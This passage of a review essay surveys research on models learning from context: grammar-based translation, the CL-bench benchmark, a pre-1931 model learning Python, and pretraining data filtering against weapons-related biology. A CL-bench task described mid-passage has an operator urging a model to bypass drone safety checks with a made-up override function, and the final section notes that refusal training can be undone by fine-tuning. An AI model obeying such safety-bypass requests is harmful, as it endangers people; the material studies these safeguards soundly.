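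A linguist who knew little or no Kanuri took the same test with the grammar and the dictionary. He glossed each English sentence, looked up the words, and consulted the relevant chapters. His translations scored 19.3 on the dictionary set, and the judge preferred them in about one pair in eight. GPT-4.1 did equally well from the sentences alone. Aycock and colleagues had speculated that language models and people learn to translate differently, since people usually benefit from explained examples. The Kanuri result suggests, more simply, that a reference grammar may not help anyone much in translating long sentences, though this result comes from only one linguist and one book.

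If a model learns mainly from examples, it might keep improving as it gets more of them. Salim, Carlin and colleagues (2026) tested this for Javanese and Sundanese in *Beyond Many-Shot Translation*, using two models of roughly 8 billion weights and increasing the prompt material from 128 tokens to about a million. They used parallel sentences, instructions with answers in the language, and ordinary web text, but no grammatical explanations.

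The gains were small for both models. From English into Javanese, parallel sentences raised the Qwen model's chrF++ score from 29.8 to 32.5 and the Llama model's from 35.8 to 39.9. Javanese web text raised Qwen's score by only 0.2. Salim and colleagues report that improvement leveled off at around 16,000 to 65,000 tokens, although in their detailed results most of Qwen's best scores came at 131,000 or 262,000. Performance dropped close to a million tokens, in some cases below its level with no examples.

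These models already knew some Javanese and Sundanese, so they had less to gain than a model learning Kalamang. *Context Volume Drives Performance* (Setiawan, Merx and Lau, 2026) found that in translation for languages with extremely little data, the number of retrieved examples mattered more than how they were chosen. But the drop in performance with very long contexts gives one plausible reason why a whole grammar can do worse than its examples alone. The explanations take up most of the book, and the model has to find the useful sentences among them.

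### Reasoning models and explicit rules

The models in the split-book experiments didn't work through a problem in writing before answering. Aycock and colleagues' prompt ruled this out by requiring the model to give its translation on the first line and explain its reasoning only afterward. Answering without written reasoning hinders the use of explanations more than the use of examples, because a model can imitate a similar sentence more or less directly, but to use a rule it has to find the right passage, recognize that it applies to the sentence, and combine it with other rules. A reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, might do much better.

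Asking for such steps doesn't seem to be enough. *Understanding In-Context Machine Translation for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) compared reference materials for Manchu, a language of northeastern China. According to the summary of its results in *Reasoning over Grammar* (Pei, Liu and colleagues, 2026), grammatical information didn't improve the translations, and prompting the model to reason step by step made them worse.

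Pei and colleagues then tried doing part of the reasoning for the model. They tested only translation into English, from Xibe, a close relative of Manchu, and Chintang, a language of Nepal with about 5,000 speakers. They used Qwen3 and Gemma 4 models, which can reason before answering. One prompt gave the dictionary entries for a sentence and a flat list of the grammar rules that applied to it. The other arranged the same rules as steps tailored to that sentence, with blanks for the model to fill in.

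For *tirat kavi pemo* in the invented language Pelu, the flat list would give the word-order rule (object, verb, subject). The steps would identify *kavi* as the verb and *tirat* as its object, leave a blank for their combined meaning, and then do the same for *pemo*, the subject.

The steps helped nearly all the models. The largest gain in chrF was 11.9 points, for a mid-sized Gemma model translating Chintang. Gains for Xibe were smaller, and the smallest model's results were mixed. Since the flat list already contained only relevant rules, the models must also have had trouble applying the rules to the sentence, not just finding them. However, the steps gave the models extra help, because Pei and colleagues took them from sentences whose structure linguists had already analyzed. Models trained to produce the analyses themselves learned the format but often got the content wrong.

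The clearest evidence that a model can translate from rules comes from Petty and colleagues' invented languages, where GPT-5, a reasoning model, did very well on small grammars with no example sentences to imitate. Each rule describes both languages at once. For instance,

VP → ⟨V NP, NP V⟩

means that a verb phrase consists of a verb followed by its object in the first language, and of the object followed by the verb in the second. Petty and colleagues present GPT-5's success as evidence against Aycock and colleagues' conclusion.

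It does refute the broad claim that language models can't translate from a grammar without examples. It is weaker evidence about books like the Kalamang grammar, because rules like the one above are complete and have no exceptions, while a linguist's prose is full of tendencies, special cases and open questions. GPT-5 also had more trouble with word endings than with word order. It did best when neither language's verbs changed to match their subjects and worst when only the target language's verbs did, even though Petty and colleagues accepted any form of the verb as correct. Translating from English into Kalamang similarly requires adding endings that English lacks.

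General reasoning ability also seems to help with unfamiliar languages, but the evidence isn't about learning from documents. In *M-GATE* (2026), turning on a model's reasoning mode improved translation in all 27 comparisons. It improved grammar judgments for most models but made them markedly worse for a few, including Mistral Small 4 and Grok 4.20. The benchmark appears to test what models learned about languages in training, without a grammar in the prompt. Linguistics competition puzzles are also an imperfect guide, because they usually ask the solver to work out a rule from a few translated sentences rather than apply a rule from a book.

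None of these newer studies repeats the Kalamang split with a reasoning model. Aycock and colleagues' result holds for the models and the book they tested, and the Kanuri study suggests the same for GPT-4.1, but it may not hold for current models. Those models could still struggle with the length of the Kalamang material, because the word list alone is as long as some of the invented grammars on which GPT-5's accuracy had already dropped sharply.

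## Learning invented rules and procedures in CL-bench

People consult reference documents more often to apply a regulation, follow a procedure or operate a machine than to translate. CL-bench, which the Chinese company Tencent and Fudan University released in February 2026, tests whether models can do such things with material absent from their training. It has 1,899 tasks that depend on 500 contexts, which include manuals, legal codes, game rules, research papers and tables of measurements.

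Dou and colleagues, who built the benchmark, report that experts spent about 20 hours on each context and its tasks. Some of the material is invented, some is altered from real sources, and some is real but obscure or very recent. The altered material, which includes historical events and mathematical definitions, is an especially good check of whether a model uses the context, because a model that relies on its stored knowledge will get the wrong answer. About half of the tasks come in sequences, where later tasks depend on the answers to earlier ones.

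### A drone delivery

In one task, the model must turn requests from the operators of an invented drone service, SkyNet Logistics, into pseudocode (a plain outline of a program) and explain its choices. The context contains the service's software manual, which lists functions for logging in, navigating, handling cargo and checking safety. One of them, `Safety_request_airspace()`, is required for a legal flight. The model's instructions are to refuse unsafe requests and offer a safe alternative that uses only functions from the manual.

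An operator asks a model to use drone D-998 for an urgent delivery of hazardous material to Sector 4 in gusting wind. He tells it to bypass the safety checks by calling `force_launch_override()`, a function that doesn't exist.

Gemini 3 Pro refused to use the function because it wasn't in the manual. But its alternative program never requested airspace, although its explanation mentioned an error code that apparently concerns this step. The program also left out the drone's number and the destination. The answer met only two of the task's four criteria, so it counted as a failure.

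The model only had to look through the manual to see that the function was missing, but writing the safe program required finding every step that applied to this flight, putting the steps in order and filling in the details of the request. Gemini's mistake resembles that of a Pelu translator who knows all the words and the word order but forgets to add the count at the end.

The model also relied on a lot of prior knowledge that wasn't in the manual, including what a function is and how to write pseudocode. Dou and colleagues acknowledge that the model supplies the reasoning, although the knowledge in their contexts is new. Success on CL-bench therefore shows that a model can combine new facts and rules with skills it already has, not that it can learn a whole skill from a document.

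### What the models solved

Dou and colleagues tested ten models three times each, with written reasoning turned on. The models solved 17.2% of the tasks on average. GPT-5.1 did best with 23.7%, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 with 21.1%, and DeepSeek V3.2 came last with 13.2%. Without the documents, GPT-5.1 solved 0.9% of a sample of 1,000 tasks.

| Category | Typical documents | Average input (tokens) | Criteria per task | Ten-model average | GPT-5.1 |
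|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain knowledge | Fictional law, a new financial instrument | 8,300 | 16.7 | 18% | 25% |
| Rule systems | Game rules, a programming language | 12,200 | 14.6 | 17% | 24% |
| Procedures | Product manuals, workflows | 8,500 | 20.1 | 19% | 24% |
| Discovery and simulation | Experimental data, a simulated environment | 16,700 | 13.7 | 12% | 18% |

The models scored about 6 points lower on discovery and simulation than on the other categories. Dou and colleagues conclude that models find it harder to discover a pattern in data than to apply a rule they are given. But the category mixes different kinds of tasks. GPT-5.1 solved 31.1% of the tasks on experimental data, well above its overall score, but only 16.8% of those on observational data. Most models solved less than 11% of the tasks in simulated environments, where the difficulty may come more from keeping track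 of a complicated system than from discovering anything.

The differences within the rule category are even larger. Every model solved more than 29% of the tasks on laws and regulations, and GPT-5.1 solved more than 40%, but most models solved less than 15% of those on invented mathematics. Tasks that call for legal advice, which belong to the domain knowledge category, were also much harder than those on regulations, by more than 25 percentage points for Qwen 3 Max. With a regulation, as with a reference manual, the model has to find the right provision and apply it. To give advice, it also has to decide which facts matter and weigh the evidence. The scores on regulations are good evidence that models can use explicit rules, even though the explanations in the Kalamang grammar did little to improve translation.

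GPT-5.2 scored 18.1%, which is 5.6 points below its predecessor, GPT-5.1. With almost 1,900 tasks, each score has a standard error of about one point, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Dou and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 often lost track of chains of cause and effect in long documents and violated constraints stated in them. GPT-5.1 also judged all the answers and might have favored its own. When Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen 3 Max judged the answers instead, they agreed with GPT-5.1 more than 90% of the time, so a large bias is unlikely, though a small one is possible.

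### What the scoring hides

Each task has a list of yes-or-no criteria. There are 31,607 criteria in all, an average of 16.6 per task, and one task has 114. They cover facts, calculations, completeness and format. One, for example, requires the answer to state the production budget of a Star Wars film given in one of the sources. The judge checks the model's final answer against each criterion, and the task counts as solved only if the answer meets every one.

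Suppose a model meets each criterion with a probability of 90%, independently of the others. Its chance of solving an average task is then

0.9^16.6 ≈ 0.17,

or 17%, almost exactly the average score of the ten models. Even to solve half of such tasks, the model would have to meet about 96% of the criteria. A low score on CL-bench is therefore compatible with getting most of the details right.

Assuming independence overstates how many criteria the models meet, though, because a model that misreads a basic rule is likely to fail several criteria at once. Wizwand's *Agentic Long-context Reasoning on CL-bench (test)*, a page on a website that collects benchmark results, gives both measures for several systems built around GPT-5-mini. The basic system solved 14% of the tasks and met 54.5% of the criteria. If it had met the criteria independently at that rate, it would have solved practically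 no tasks, so it must have gotten some tasks entirely right and done badly on others. A model that solves about one task in six may therefore meet little more than half of the criteria, not 90%.

That is still much more than the headline scores suggest. *CL-bench Life* (2026), a later benchmark from the same team, shows a similar pattern with everyday material such as group chats, personal notes and fitness logs. The best model, GPT-5.4, solved 19.3% of the tasks when it had to meet every criterion, and passed about 77% when it had to meet only 60% of them. In one task, it read four months of bank statements and identified convenience stores as the main drain on the person's money, but got the monthly totals wrong.

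CL-bench therefore shows that models rarely use a document without making any mistakes, not that they barely learn from context. How much this matters depends on the mistake. In one task, GPT-5.2 correctly calculated the angle at which an electron entered a magnetic field, using data on the electron's path. It failed the task because it didn't justify an assumption about the field's direction or give the units of the position variables. Leaving out the airspace request in the drone task was a more serious error because the flight would have been illegal, but CL-bench counts the two failures the same.

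Strict scoring also weakens the evidence that the content was absent from pretraining. A model that met half of the criteria from stored knowledge could still solve almost no tasks. GPT-5.1's score of 0.9% without documents shows that it needed them to answer completely, but it may have known something about many of the subjects. For instance, pretraining could well have covered the budget of a Star Wars film.

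It's also unclear what a good score would be, because Dou and colleagues didn't test any people. Even a perfect model might not reach 100%. If the judge, GPT-5.1, wrongly rejected 1% of the criteria that an answer met, a perfect model would fail about 15% of the tasks. People who checked 100 of the judge's verdicts found that more than 90% were correct.

### Ignoring a document and misusing it

Dou and colleagues classified the errors in the failed answers, and many answers had more than one kind. Of GPT-5.1's failures, 55% ignored something relevant in the context, 62% misused something in it and 35% broke a formatting instruction. About 1% were refusals, which usually cited a lack of necessary information.

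Weaker models ignored more of the context. DeepSeek V3.2 ignored part of it in 66% of its failures and misused it in 60%, the latter slightly less often than GPT-5.1. When the tasks each model solved are also counted, DeepSeek ignored part of the context in about 57% of tasks and GPT-5.1 in 42%. DeepSeek misused it in 52% and GPT-5.1 in 47%. GPT-5.1's advantage came more from noticing what was in the document than from applying it correctly.

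Format errors are different because a model can understand a document perfectly and still format its answer incorrectly. Since an answer can have more than one kind of error, the percentages don't show how many answers failed only because of their format.

More reasoning raised GPT-5.1's score by only 2.5 points, from 21.2% at low effort to 23.7% at high effort. Kimi K2 gained the most, 5.7 points on average, when Dou and colleagues turned on its reasoning mode. GPT-5.2 gained almost nothing on several kinds of task and did worse on some. The benefit was generally larger with long documents. On *CL-bench Life*, GPT-5.4 improved more, from roughly 15% at low effort to about 22% at the highest setting, but it wrote far more reasoning.

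### Whether long documents are the problem

Scores on CL-bench fall steeply as the documents get longer. Most models solved roughly 25% to 35% of the tasks with contexts of up to 4,000 tokens, but only 5% to 10% of those with more than 32,000. GPT-5.1 held up best and still solved 16.2% of the tasks with the longest contexts. (Dou and colleagues also mention inputs of more than 120,000 tokens, but this must be an error, because their own statistics put the longest input at 65,000.)

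This doesn't prove that length itself is the problem, because long documents may come with harder tasks. The discovery and simulation category, for example, has the longest inputs and the lowest scores. A better experiment would give models the same task with a short document and with that document padded with irrelevant text.

The later benchmarks don't show such a clear decline. On *CL-bench Life*, scores didn't consistently fall with length when the models used reasoning, and GPT-5.4 did best, at 23.1%, on contexts over 32,000 tokens. But hardly any of the benchmark's group chats or notes are that long, so its longest contexts are nearly all logs and other activity records, and the comparison also mixes length with the type of material.

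Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) found practically no correlation between input length and score for Qwen3.6-27B on *CLBench-V*, a benchmark that includes images. InternVL3.5 did slightly worse on longer inputs, but this was due to a few extremely long ones, including financial reports that exceeded its context window. Without those reports, the correlation was slightly positive.

Document length probably matters less than the CL-bench scores suggest, at least for documents well within a model's limits. But those limits can be lower than the advertised context window, as Qwen-Long's poor results with the whole Kalamang grammar showed.

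### Training models to use documents

A model's stored knowledge can interfere with how it uses a document. *Context-CoT* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a small model that answers a question about a dishwasher manual by relying on what it already knows and making assumptions that the manual doesn't support. Jin and colleagues tried to correct this by fine-tuning models on worked solutions in which every step draws on the document.

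They first generated 705 contexts with 4,179 questions, using the same four categories as CL-bench but none of its content. For each question, a strong "teacher" model extracted the relevant rules and definitions from the document, then reasoned from them to an answer. A separate judge, given the correct answer and the criteria, checked both the teacher's answer and its reasoning.

If a solution failed, the teacher received only one of the criteria it had missed and tried again. Jin and colleagues never gave it the correct answer, because it might then have written a plausible justification without using the document. A smaller model trained on such solutions would learn to justify answers instead of finding them.

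Several solutions to the same question often passed, so Jin and colleagues finished by choosing the one that best suited the smaller model. They preferred solutions whose steps were about equally hard for that model to predict and that most reduced its uncertainty about the right answer. They then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, which has 4 billion weights, and a Llama model with 3 billion.

Jin and colleagues report significant gains on CL-bench, especially on domain knowledge, and substantially fewer errors where the model ignores the context. This is plausible, since Šnajdr and colleagues also found that small models can get better at using reference material for a language without learning the language itself. But the training tasks are probably easier than those in CL-bench. They average only 7.3 criteria, and about 85% of the teacher's solutions passed, though hints helped with some.

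ContextGuard, another method for small models, raised the score of Qwen3.5-9B from 10.4% to 15.8%, according to Wizwand's *Context Learning Task-Solving on CL-Bench*. That's a large relative improvement, but it only brings the model close to the February average for much larger ones.

### Documents with images

Real manuals and scientific papers also contain diagrams, charts and photographs. CLBench-V has 3,443 questions about such material. Some only require finding evidence in an image, while others require applying new information or learning a new rule. Wei and colleagues tested six models, and the best overall score was 0.28 out of 1. They describe the results as preliminary.

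The most relevant questions are 96 CL-bench tasks with their tables turned into images. Four of the six models solved none. GPT-5.4 solved one and Qwen3.6-27B solved nine, but Qwen3.6-27B was also the judge, so its lead may partly reflect a preference for its own answers. Reading tables from images seems to make the tasks considerably harder, but these tasks may also be harder than average as plain text, so the images may not account for all of the failures.

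The overall ranking is less informative. InternVL3.5, with 30 billion weights, came first largely because of a single set of 1,063 multiple-choice questions about scientific figures, which makes up nearly a third of the benchmark. It scored 0.48 on that set, and no other model scored above 0.16. It also did best at predicting the findings of medical papers after reading everything before the results section. For each paper, the score is

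max(0, (correct findings − unsupported findings) / actual findings).

InternVL3.5 scored 0.41 on these papers and GPT-5.4 scored 0.08. The findings aren't in the text the model reads, so the task tests forecasting more than learning from a document. The formula also penalizes each extra finding a model proposes, which may have lowered the scores of models that tend to give long answers.

### Scores since February 2026

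The best models have come only slightly closer to a perfect score since CL-bench came out. Wizwand's *CL-Bench* listed the highest score as 25.8% in June 2026, without naming the model. That is 2.1 points above GPT-5.1's original result, a difference small enough that a change in the judge's settings could matter. Tencent Hunyuan's *CL-bench*, the project's own page, specifies low reasoning effort for the judge. Developers can run the test themselves and submit their graded answers to the project's public leaderboard, and the team verifies the submissions. Epoch AI's *CL-bench*, from a research organization that tracks AI progress, takes its results from the same leaderboard.

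*CL-bench Life* allows a rough check on the June figure. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 13.2% on CL-bench and 9.5% on *CL-bench Life*. If the difference is similar for other models, GPT-5.4's score of 19.3% on *CL-bench Life* corresponds to between 23% and 27% on CL-bench, about the same as the June figure. This estimate relies on a single model tested on both benchmarks, and neither source covers models released after June.

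Tencent, which helped build both benchmarks, claims in *Hy3 preview* that its newer model is significantly better at learning from context. That model came fourth on *CL-bench Life*, with 15.7%.

Progress is easier to see among smaller models. Wizwand's *Long Context & Context Learning on CL-Bench* lists Qwen3.5-35B-A3B at 15.5% in March 2026. This model uses about 3 billion of its 35 billion weights for each token, yet it scored higher than two much larger models did in February, Qwen 3 Max (14.1%) and DeepSeek V3.2 (13.2%). The comparison is approximate because different teams ran the tests.

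Software that helps a model work through its documents may also improve results. With an addition called PEEK, the GPT-5-mini system solved 26% of the tasks instead of 14% and met 63.4% of the criteria instead of 54.5%. However, Wizwand's solve rates for these systems are all even whole numbers, which suggests a sample of only about 50 tasks. PEEK's advantage would then be 13 solved tasks against 7, and some of it could be due to chance.

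## Learning Python with a model trained only on text from before 1931

The documents in CL-bench were new to the models, but most came from fields the models already knew, such as law and programming. A harder case is a document about a field that pretraining left out entirely. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, created such a case by training a model only on English text from before 1931. They then showed it a few programs in Python, which first appeared in 1991, and asked it to write new ones.

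### talkie and its modern twin

The model, talkie, has 13 billion weights. Its training corpus contains 260 billion tokens from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. Levine and colleagues chose the end of 1930 as the cutoff because works up to that date are out of copyright in the United States.

They also trained a second model of the same design on FineWeb, a collection of modern web pages. Both models are free to download from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The second model's corpus also has 260 billion tokens, according to Hugging Face's *talkie-web-13b-base*, and the two models took the same amount of computation to train, according to Hugging Face's *talkie 13b*. Any difference between them should therefore come from their training text.

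An exchange with talkie's chat version suggests that it knows little about computing. Willison (2026), in a post also called *Introducing talkie*, asked it for an SVG (a picture written as code) of a pelican riding a bicycle. The model didn't recognize this as a request for code. It replied that such an SVG "was generated in 1860" and described how the bird sat on the saddle.

Text from before 1931 contains some of the ideas behind programming, including arithmetic, algebra, ciphers, George Boole's logic, and step-by-step instructions such as recipes. A model could draw on these to make sense of the first Python program it sees.

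### The coding test and pass@100

The problems came from HumanEval, a set of programming exercises introduced in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021). HumanEval has 164 handwritten problems, according to *AutoTest* (2024). Each gives a function's name and inputs and describes what the function should do. The model writes the rest, and software runs the result against an average of 7.7 tests per problem.

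Levine and colleagues put randomly chosen Python functions in the prompt as examples, followed by the problem. They tested pairs of models at several sizes, one trained on the old text and the other on the modern web. Their training compute spans roughly a thousandfold range, with talkie at the top at about 2 × 10²² operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token.

Each model got 100 attempts at each problem, and the problem counted as solved if at least one attempt passed. This measure is called pass@100. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem in one attempt, its chance of at least one success is

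1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰.

For p = 1%, the chance that all 100 attempts fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, which leaves a 63% chance of success.

| Chance of success per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 100 |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 10% |
| 1% | 63% |
| 5% | 99.4% |

pass@100 is useful for detecting a faint ability, but it says little about reliability. A model that succeeds once in 100 attempts is of practical use only if something can pick out the right attempt, as HumanEval's tests do. The measure is more informative about failure. If a model fails a problem 100 times in a row, its chance of success per attempt is probably below 3%.

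The models trained on old text improved slowly and steadily as training compute rose, but they did far worse than their modern counterparts at every scale that Levine and colleagues highlight. Levine and colleagues published the results as a chart without exact scores. The chart's score axis ends at 25%, so even the modern models solved no more than about a quarter of the problems. Each problem is worth 0.6 percentage points, so a slow improvement may amount to only a handful of additional problems.

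The gap between the twins doesn't measure learning from context, because the modern models could also use what they had learned from code in the web text. To measure that learning, we would need the old-text models' scores without the example functions, which Levine and colleagues don't report. Those scores would presumably be close to zero, given talkie's reply about the pelican. If so, the few problems the old-text models solved are evidence that they learned a little from the examples.

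### Decoding a cipher

All the correct programs the old-text models wrote were either very simple one-liners, such as one that adds two inputs, or small modifications of programs in the prompt. The most interesting one solves a problem about a cipher.

The problem supplies a function called `encode_shift`, which moves every letter five places forward in the alphabet and starts again at "a" after "z". The model has to write `decode_shift`, which recovers the original text. If we number the letters from 0 (a) to 25 (z), the two functions are

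encoded letter = (original letter + 5) mod 26

original letter = (encoded letter − 5) mod 26,

where "mod 26" means the remainder after division by 26. The letter "x" is number 23, so encoding gives 28 mod 26 = 2, which is "c". Decoding "c" gives −3 mod 26 = 23, which is "x" again.

talkie copied the body of the encoding function and changed one character, the plus sign before the 5, to a minus sign. This was exactly the right change. The function contains another plus sign, which converts the letter's number back into a character, and talkie correctly left that one alone. Levine and colleagues say that the success suggests an understanding of inverse functions.

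That is plausible, but the evidence is weak because the model had 100 attempts. If it tended to copy the function above and had a 1% chance per attempt of changing that particular plus sign to a minus sign, it would have a 63% chance of solving the problem at least once without understanding decoding. Levine and colleagues don't say how many attempts were correct. A better test would be to ask the model for a second function that encodes text and check whether it writes the minus sign less often than when asked to decode.

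The solution also benefited from a Python convention that the model probably didn't know. In Python, the remainder of −3 divided by 26 is 23. In some other languages, including C, it is −3, and the same program would turn "c" into "^" instead of "x".

Even if talkie did understand the task, it didn't learn about inverses from the prompt. Books from before 1931 explain ciphers and cover addition and subtraction at length, so talkie had already learned in pretraining that decoding undoes encoding, and it got the notation from the prompt. Similarly, a model translating from Kalamang gets the words from the documents but already knows about dogs and fish.

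### Leaked text, scanning errors and short prompts

talkie's corpus isn't perfectly clean. Asked who was president of the United States in 1936, the model named Franklin D. Roosevelt, who took office in 1933, and listed some of his legislation. It also knows about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. Later text can get into the corpus if a document has the wrong date in its catalog entry, or if an old book has a modern introduction or footnotes. Levine and colleagues filtered the corpus with a classifier that looks for anachronistic phrases, but it missed some.

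Levine and colleagues call models of this kind "contamination-free by construction", which is too strong. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) cites the Roosevelt answer as an example of leakage. It also mentions a model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 that produced the phrase "Digitized by Google". This kind of leak is more relevant to Python because it shows that traces of the computer age can enter a corpus through scans. Luo and colleagues had to remove web addresses and HTML, the code used for web pages, from their own corpus.

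Still, leakage probably had little effect on the coding test. A modern introduction to an old book may well mention Roosevelt, but it rarely contains Python. Any leaked code would also have raised the scores, which are very low.

Scanning errors would have had the opposite effect. All the old text had to be transcribed from paper, mostly by software that makes many mistakes. In controlled experiments, Levine and colleagues found that models trained on such transcriptions reached 30% of the performance of models trained with the same amount of compute on the same texts transcribed by people. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Their printed sample from *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* has brackets and carets in the middle of words. A model trained on pages like this may learn to treat odd symbols as noise, which would be a handicap in Python, where a single wrong symbol can stop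 a program from running.

But the errors probably don't explain most of the gap. talkie performed about as well as its twin on tests of basic language understanding and numeracy. It did worse on tests of knowledge, and removing the questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved that difference.

The prompt is a more serious limitation. The Hugging Face page for a converted copy of the model, *talkie-1930-13b-base-hf*, lists a context window of 2,048 tokens, the same as GPT-3's. That leaves room for perhaps a dozen short functions and the problem. The examples were also chosen at random, so those for a problem about sorting a list might not have included any lists or sorting. Nothing in the prompt explained what a function is, what indentation means, or that a computer would run the result.

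The experiment therefore tested whether the models could imitate examples, but not whether they could learn from a manual. In the Kalamang tests, examples helped more than explanations, but those models had already learned what a sentence is during pretraining. A model whose training data contained no programs may need explanations more.

### Training talkie on code

Further training can teach talkie much more programming than such a short prompt can. Hugging Face's *talkie-1930-coder* describes a version that its developer fine-tuned on 100,000 step-by-step records of an AI system repairing software. This version solved an average of 4.5% (20) of 446 tasks from SWE-bench Verified over five runs, each task requiring a fix for a reported fault in a real software project. The modern twin, with the same extra training, solved 5.8%. The margins of error are 0.7 and 1.0 percentage points, so the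 difference could easily be due to chance.

These tasks are much harder than adding two inputs, and the model had only one attempt at each per run. After enough training, a model that could write one-line programs after seeing a few examples could also repair some real software. It scored close to a twin model that had seen code throughout pretraining, but both scores are so low that the two models could still differ considerably in ability.

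The records used for talkie's extra training would total about 1.4 billion tokens if they are as long as similar records used for *mini-coder*, a pair of small programming models, which average about 14,000 tokens each. That is hundreds of thousands of times what fits in talkie's context window, but only about half a percent of the size of its pretraining corpus. So a model that can't learn a missing subject from a short prompt may still learn it from a fairly modest amount of fine-tuning. This possibility also matters for models whose developers removed a subject on purpose.

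Training also works better than context for models that already know how to program. *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (2026) tested modern models on Gleam and MoonBit, two languages that models have had very little chance to learn. Fine-tuning gave better results than in-context learning with the same models. Further pretraining was better still, because it could use whole files of code and the languages' documentation, while fine-tuning required pairs of descriptions and programs.

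The further pretraining used only 28.3 million tokens for Gleam and 13.7 million for MoonBit, about a hundredth of the text in talkie's coding records. With this training, a model with 8 billion weights scored 36.8% on a MoonBit version of HumanEval. This result and talkie's come from different tests and can't be compared directly, but they fit the idea that a new programming language is much easier to learn for a model that already knows others.

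### How much a model needs to know already

talkie may have done badly because it lacked the ideas behind programming, or because it isn't good at learning from context in general. The two explanations have different implications. If the first is right, a more capable model with the same gap in its knowledge would have similar trouble. If the second is right, a more capable model might learn Python from the prompt despite the gap.

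There is some reason to suspect general weakness. Luo and colleagues compared talkie with modern models on standard tests.

| Model | Weights | Easy science questions | Hard science questions | Choosing how a passage continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% | 49.8% |
| GPT-2 XL (2019) | 1.55 billion | 50.8% | 28.2% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-4B (2025) | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% | 65.9% |

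talkie is slightly ahead of a much smaller model from 2019 and well behind a small model from 2025. The tests are somewhat unfair to it, since they use modern English and partly modern subjects. But weak models often make poor use of material in the prompt, as the smallest nanochat models did, so a model only a little better than GPT-2 might struggle with any unfamiliar document.

Comparing talkie with its twin could help to decide between the explanations. The twin already knows Python, so both models would have to learn something that neither corpus contains, such as the invented language Pelu. If they learned Pelu equally well, talkie's difficulty with Python would probably be due to missing background. Levine and colleagues don't report such a comparison.

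Having the relevant ideas in the corpus may not be enough either. Sloan (2026), in *Talkie and Claude (no, the other one)*, asked talkie whether electric circuits might correspond to Boole's logic. Claude Shannon showed in the 1930s that they do, and his result underlies digital electronics. Although talkie had learned about both subjects, it answered that the propositions of logic had nothing to do with electricity. Sloan admits the test wasn't fair, because talkie hasn't been trained to reason at length before it answers. The test was also a single question, and it required making a discovery, which is harder than following an explanation of one.

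Sloan also observes that an intelligent person from the 1930s could easily learn Python, whereas talkie can't, "not really". But that person could read a whole textbook, run programs, see the error messages and practice for weeks, while talkie had about 2,000 tokens, couldn't run anything, and started over with each attempt. The human learner of Kalamang had a similar advantage over the models.

### A larger model

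In April 2026, Levine and colleagues were training a larger old-text model, which they expected to reach the level of GPT-3 and hoped to release that summer. It doesn't appear to have come out by early October. They also estimated that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Nobody seems to have published a test in which such a model is given a long programming tutorial.

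GPT-3 took about 15 times as much computation to train as talkie. If the new model takes about as much as GPT-3, and scores on HumanEval keep rising slowly, it should solve only a few more problems than talkie. But the pace may change, because a program has to be right in every detail.

Suppose a one-line program requires 10 choices, a longer program requires 50, and a model makes each choice correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others. The model would write the one-line program correctly in about 11% of attempts, so it would almost certainly succeed at least once in 100 attempts. It would have only a 0.14% chance of writing the longer program correctly at least once in 100 attempts. If it made each choice correctly 90% of the time, that chance would rise to 40%.

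Real errors aren't independent, and some problems may require an idea the model lacks completely, and then no number of attempts would help. Still, the calculation shows how a model could make progress with Python while solving almost nothing beyond one-line programs, and why its score might then rise quickly.

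## Answering biology questions after the relevant documents were filtered out

talkie's training text contained nothing about computers. A developer who wants a model to be useless for making weapons would remove much less than a whole field, because biologists and doctors still need the surrounding science. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed only documents close to weapons-related biology and trained models on the rest. They then gave the models closed-book and open-book tests on the missing subject. The team came from EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford.

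O'Brien and colleagues were mainly interested in open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. After pretraining, developers usually teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, but this leaves the knowledge in the weights, and a few hundred steps of further training can typically bring it back. O'Brien and colleagues expected a model to be much harder to misuse if it had never learned the material.

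### A keyword list and a classifier

The filter has two stages. In the first, a program checks each document against a list of 6,178 technical terms. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model extract these terms from 15,231 papers that experts had marked as proxy knowledge, then dropped terms that were too common in other biology papers. About 92% of the pretraining documents passed this check.

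In the second stage, a small language model, ModernBERT, estimates the probability that each document containing at least two of the terms is on the subject. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned it on about 198,000 labeled documents. Most text on the web doesn't look like a scientific paper, so they also used a language model to rewrite the papers as lectures, exams and articles, and added these versions to the training data.

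Building and running both stages took 0.83% as much compute as training a model. About half of that went into generating the classifier's training data.

The strong version of the filter skips the classifier and discards every document with two or more terms from the list. This removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents, or about 35 million out of 410 million. Many of them were probably harmless, because the list includes terms that are common in ordinary medicine and biology, such as "hematopoiesis" (the formation of blood cells), "microcephaly" and "bioinformatics". In a test on labeled documents, the list flagged 98% of those on the subject, but more than half of the documents it flagged were about something else.

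O'Brien and colleagues also tried a very lenient filter, which removed only documents the classifier rated at least 50% likely to be on the subject. It removed 0.94% of the pretraining documents, about a ninth of what the keyword list alone removed.

Each model has 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens, which took about as much compute as training talkie. The first 500 billion tokens were web pages. The last 50 billion were half web pages and half other material, such as scientific papers, Wikipedia articles, and questions with answers. O'Brien and colleagues' weak filter uses the keyword list alone for the first stage of training and both the list and the classifier for the last. All the models trained on the same number of tokens, so the filtered ones trained on some of the remaining documents more than once.

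### What the filtered models knew

O'Brien and colleagues measured proxy knowledge with the biology part of WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a public set of four-option multiple-choice questions written by experts.

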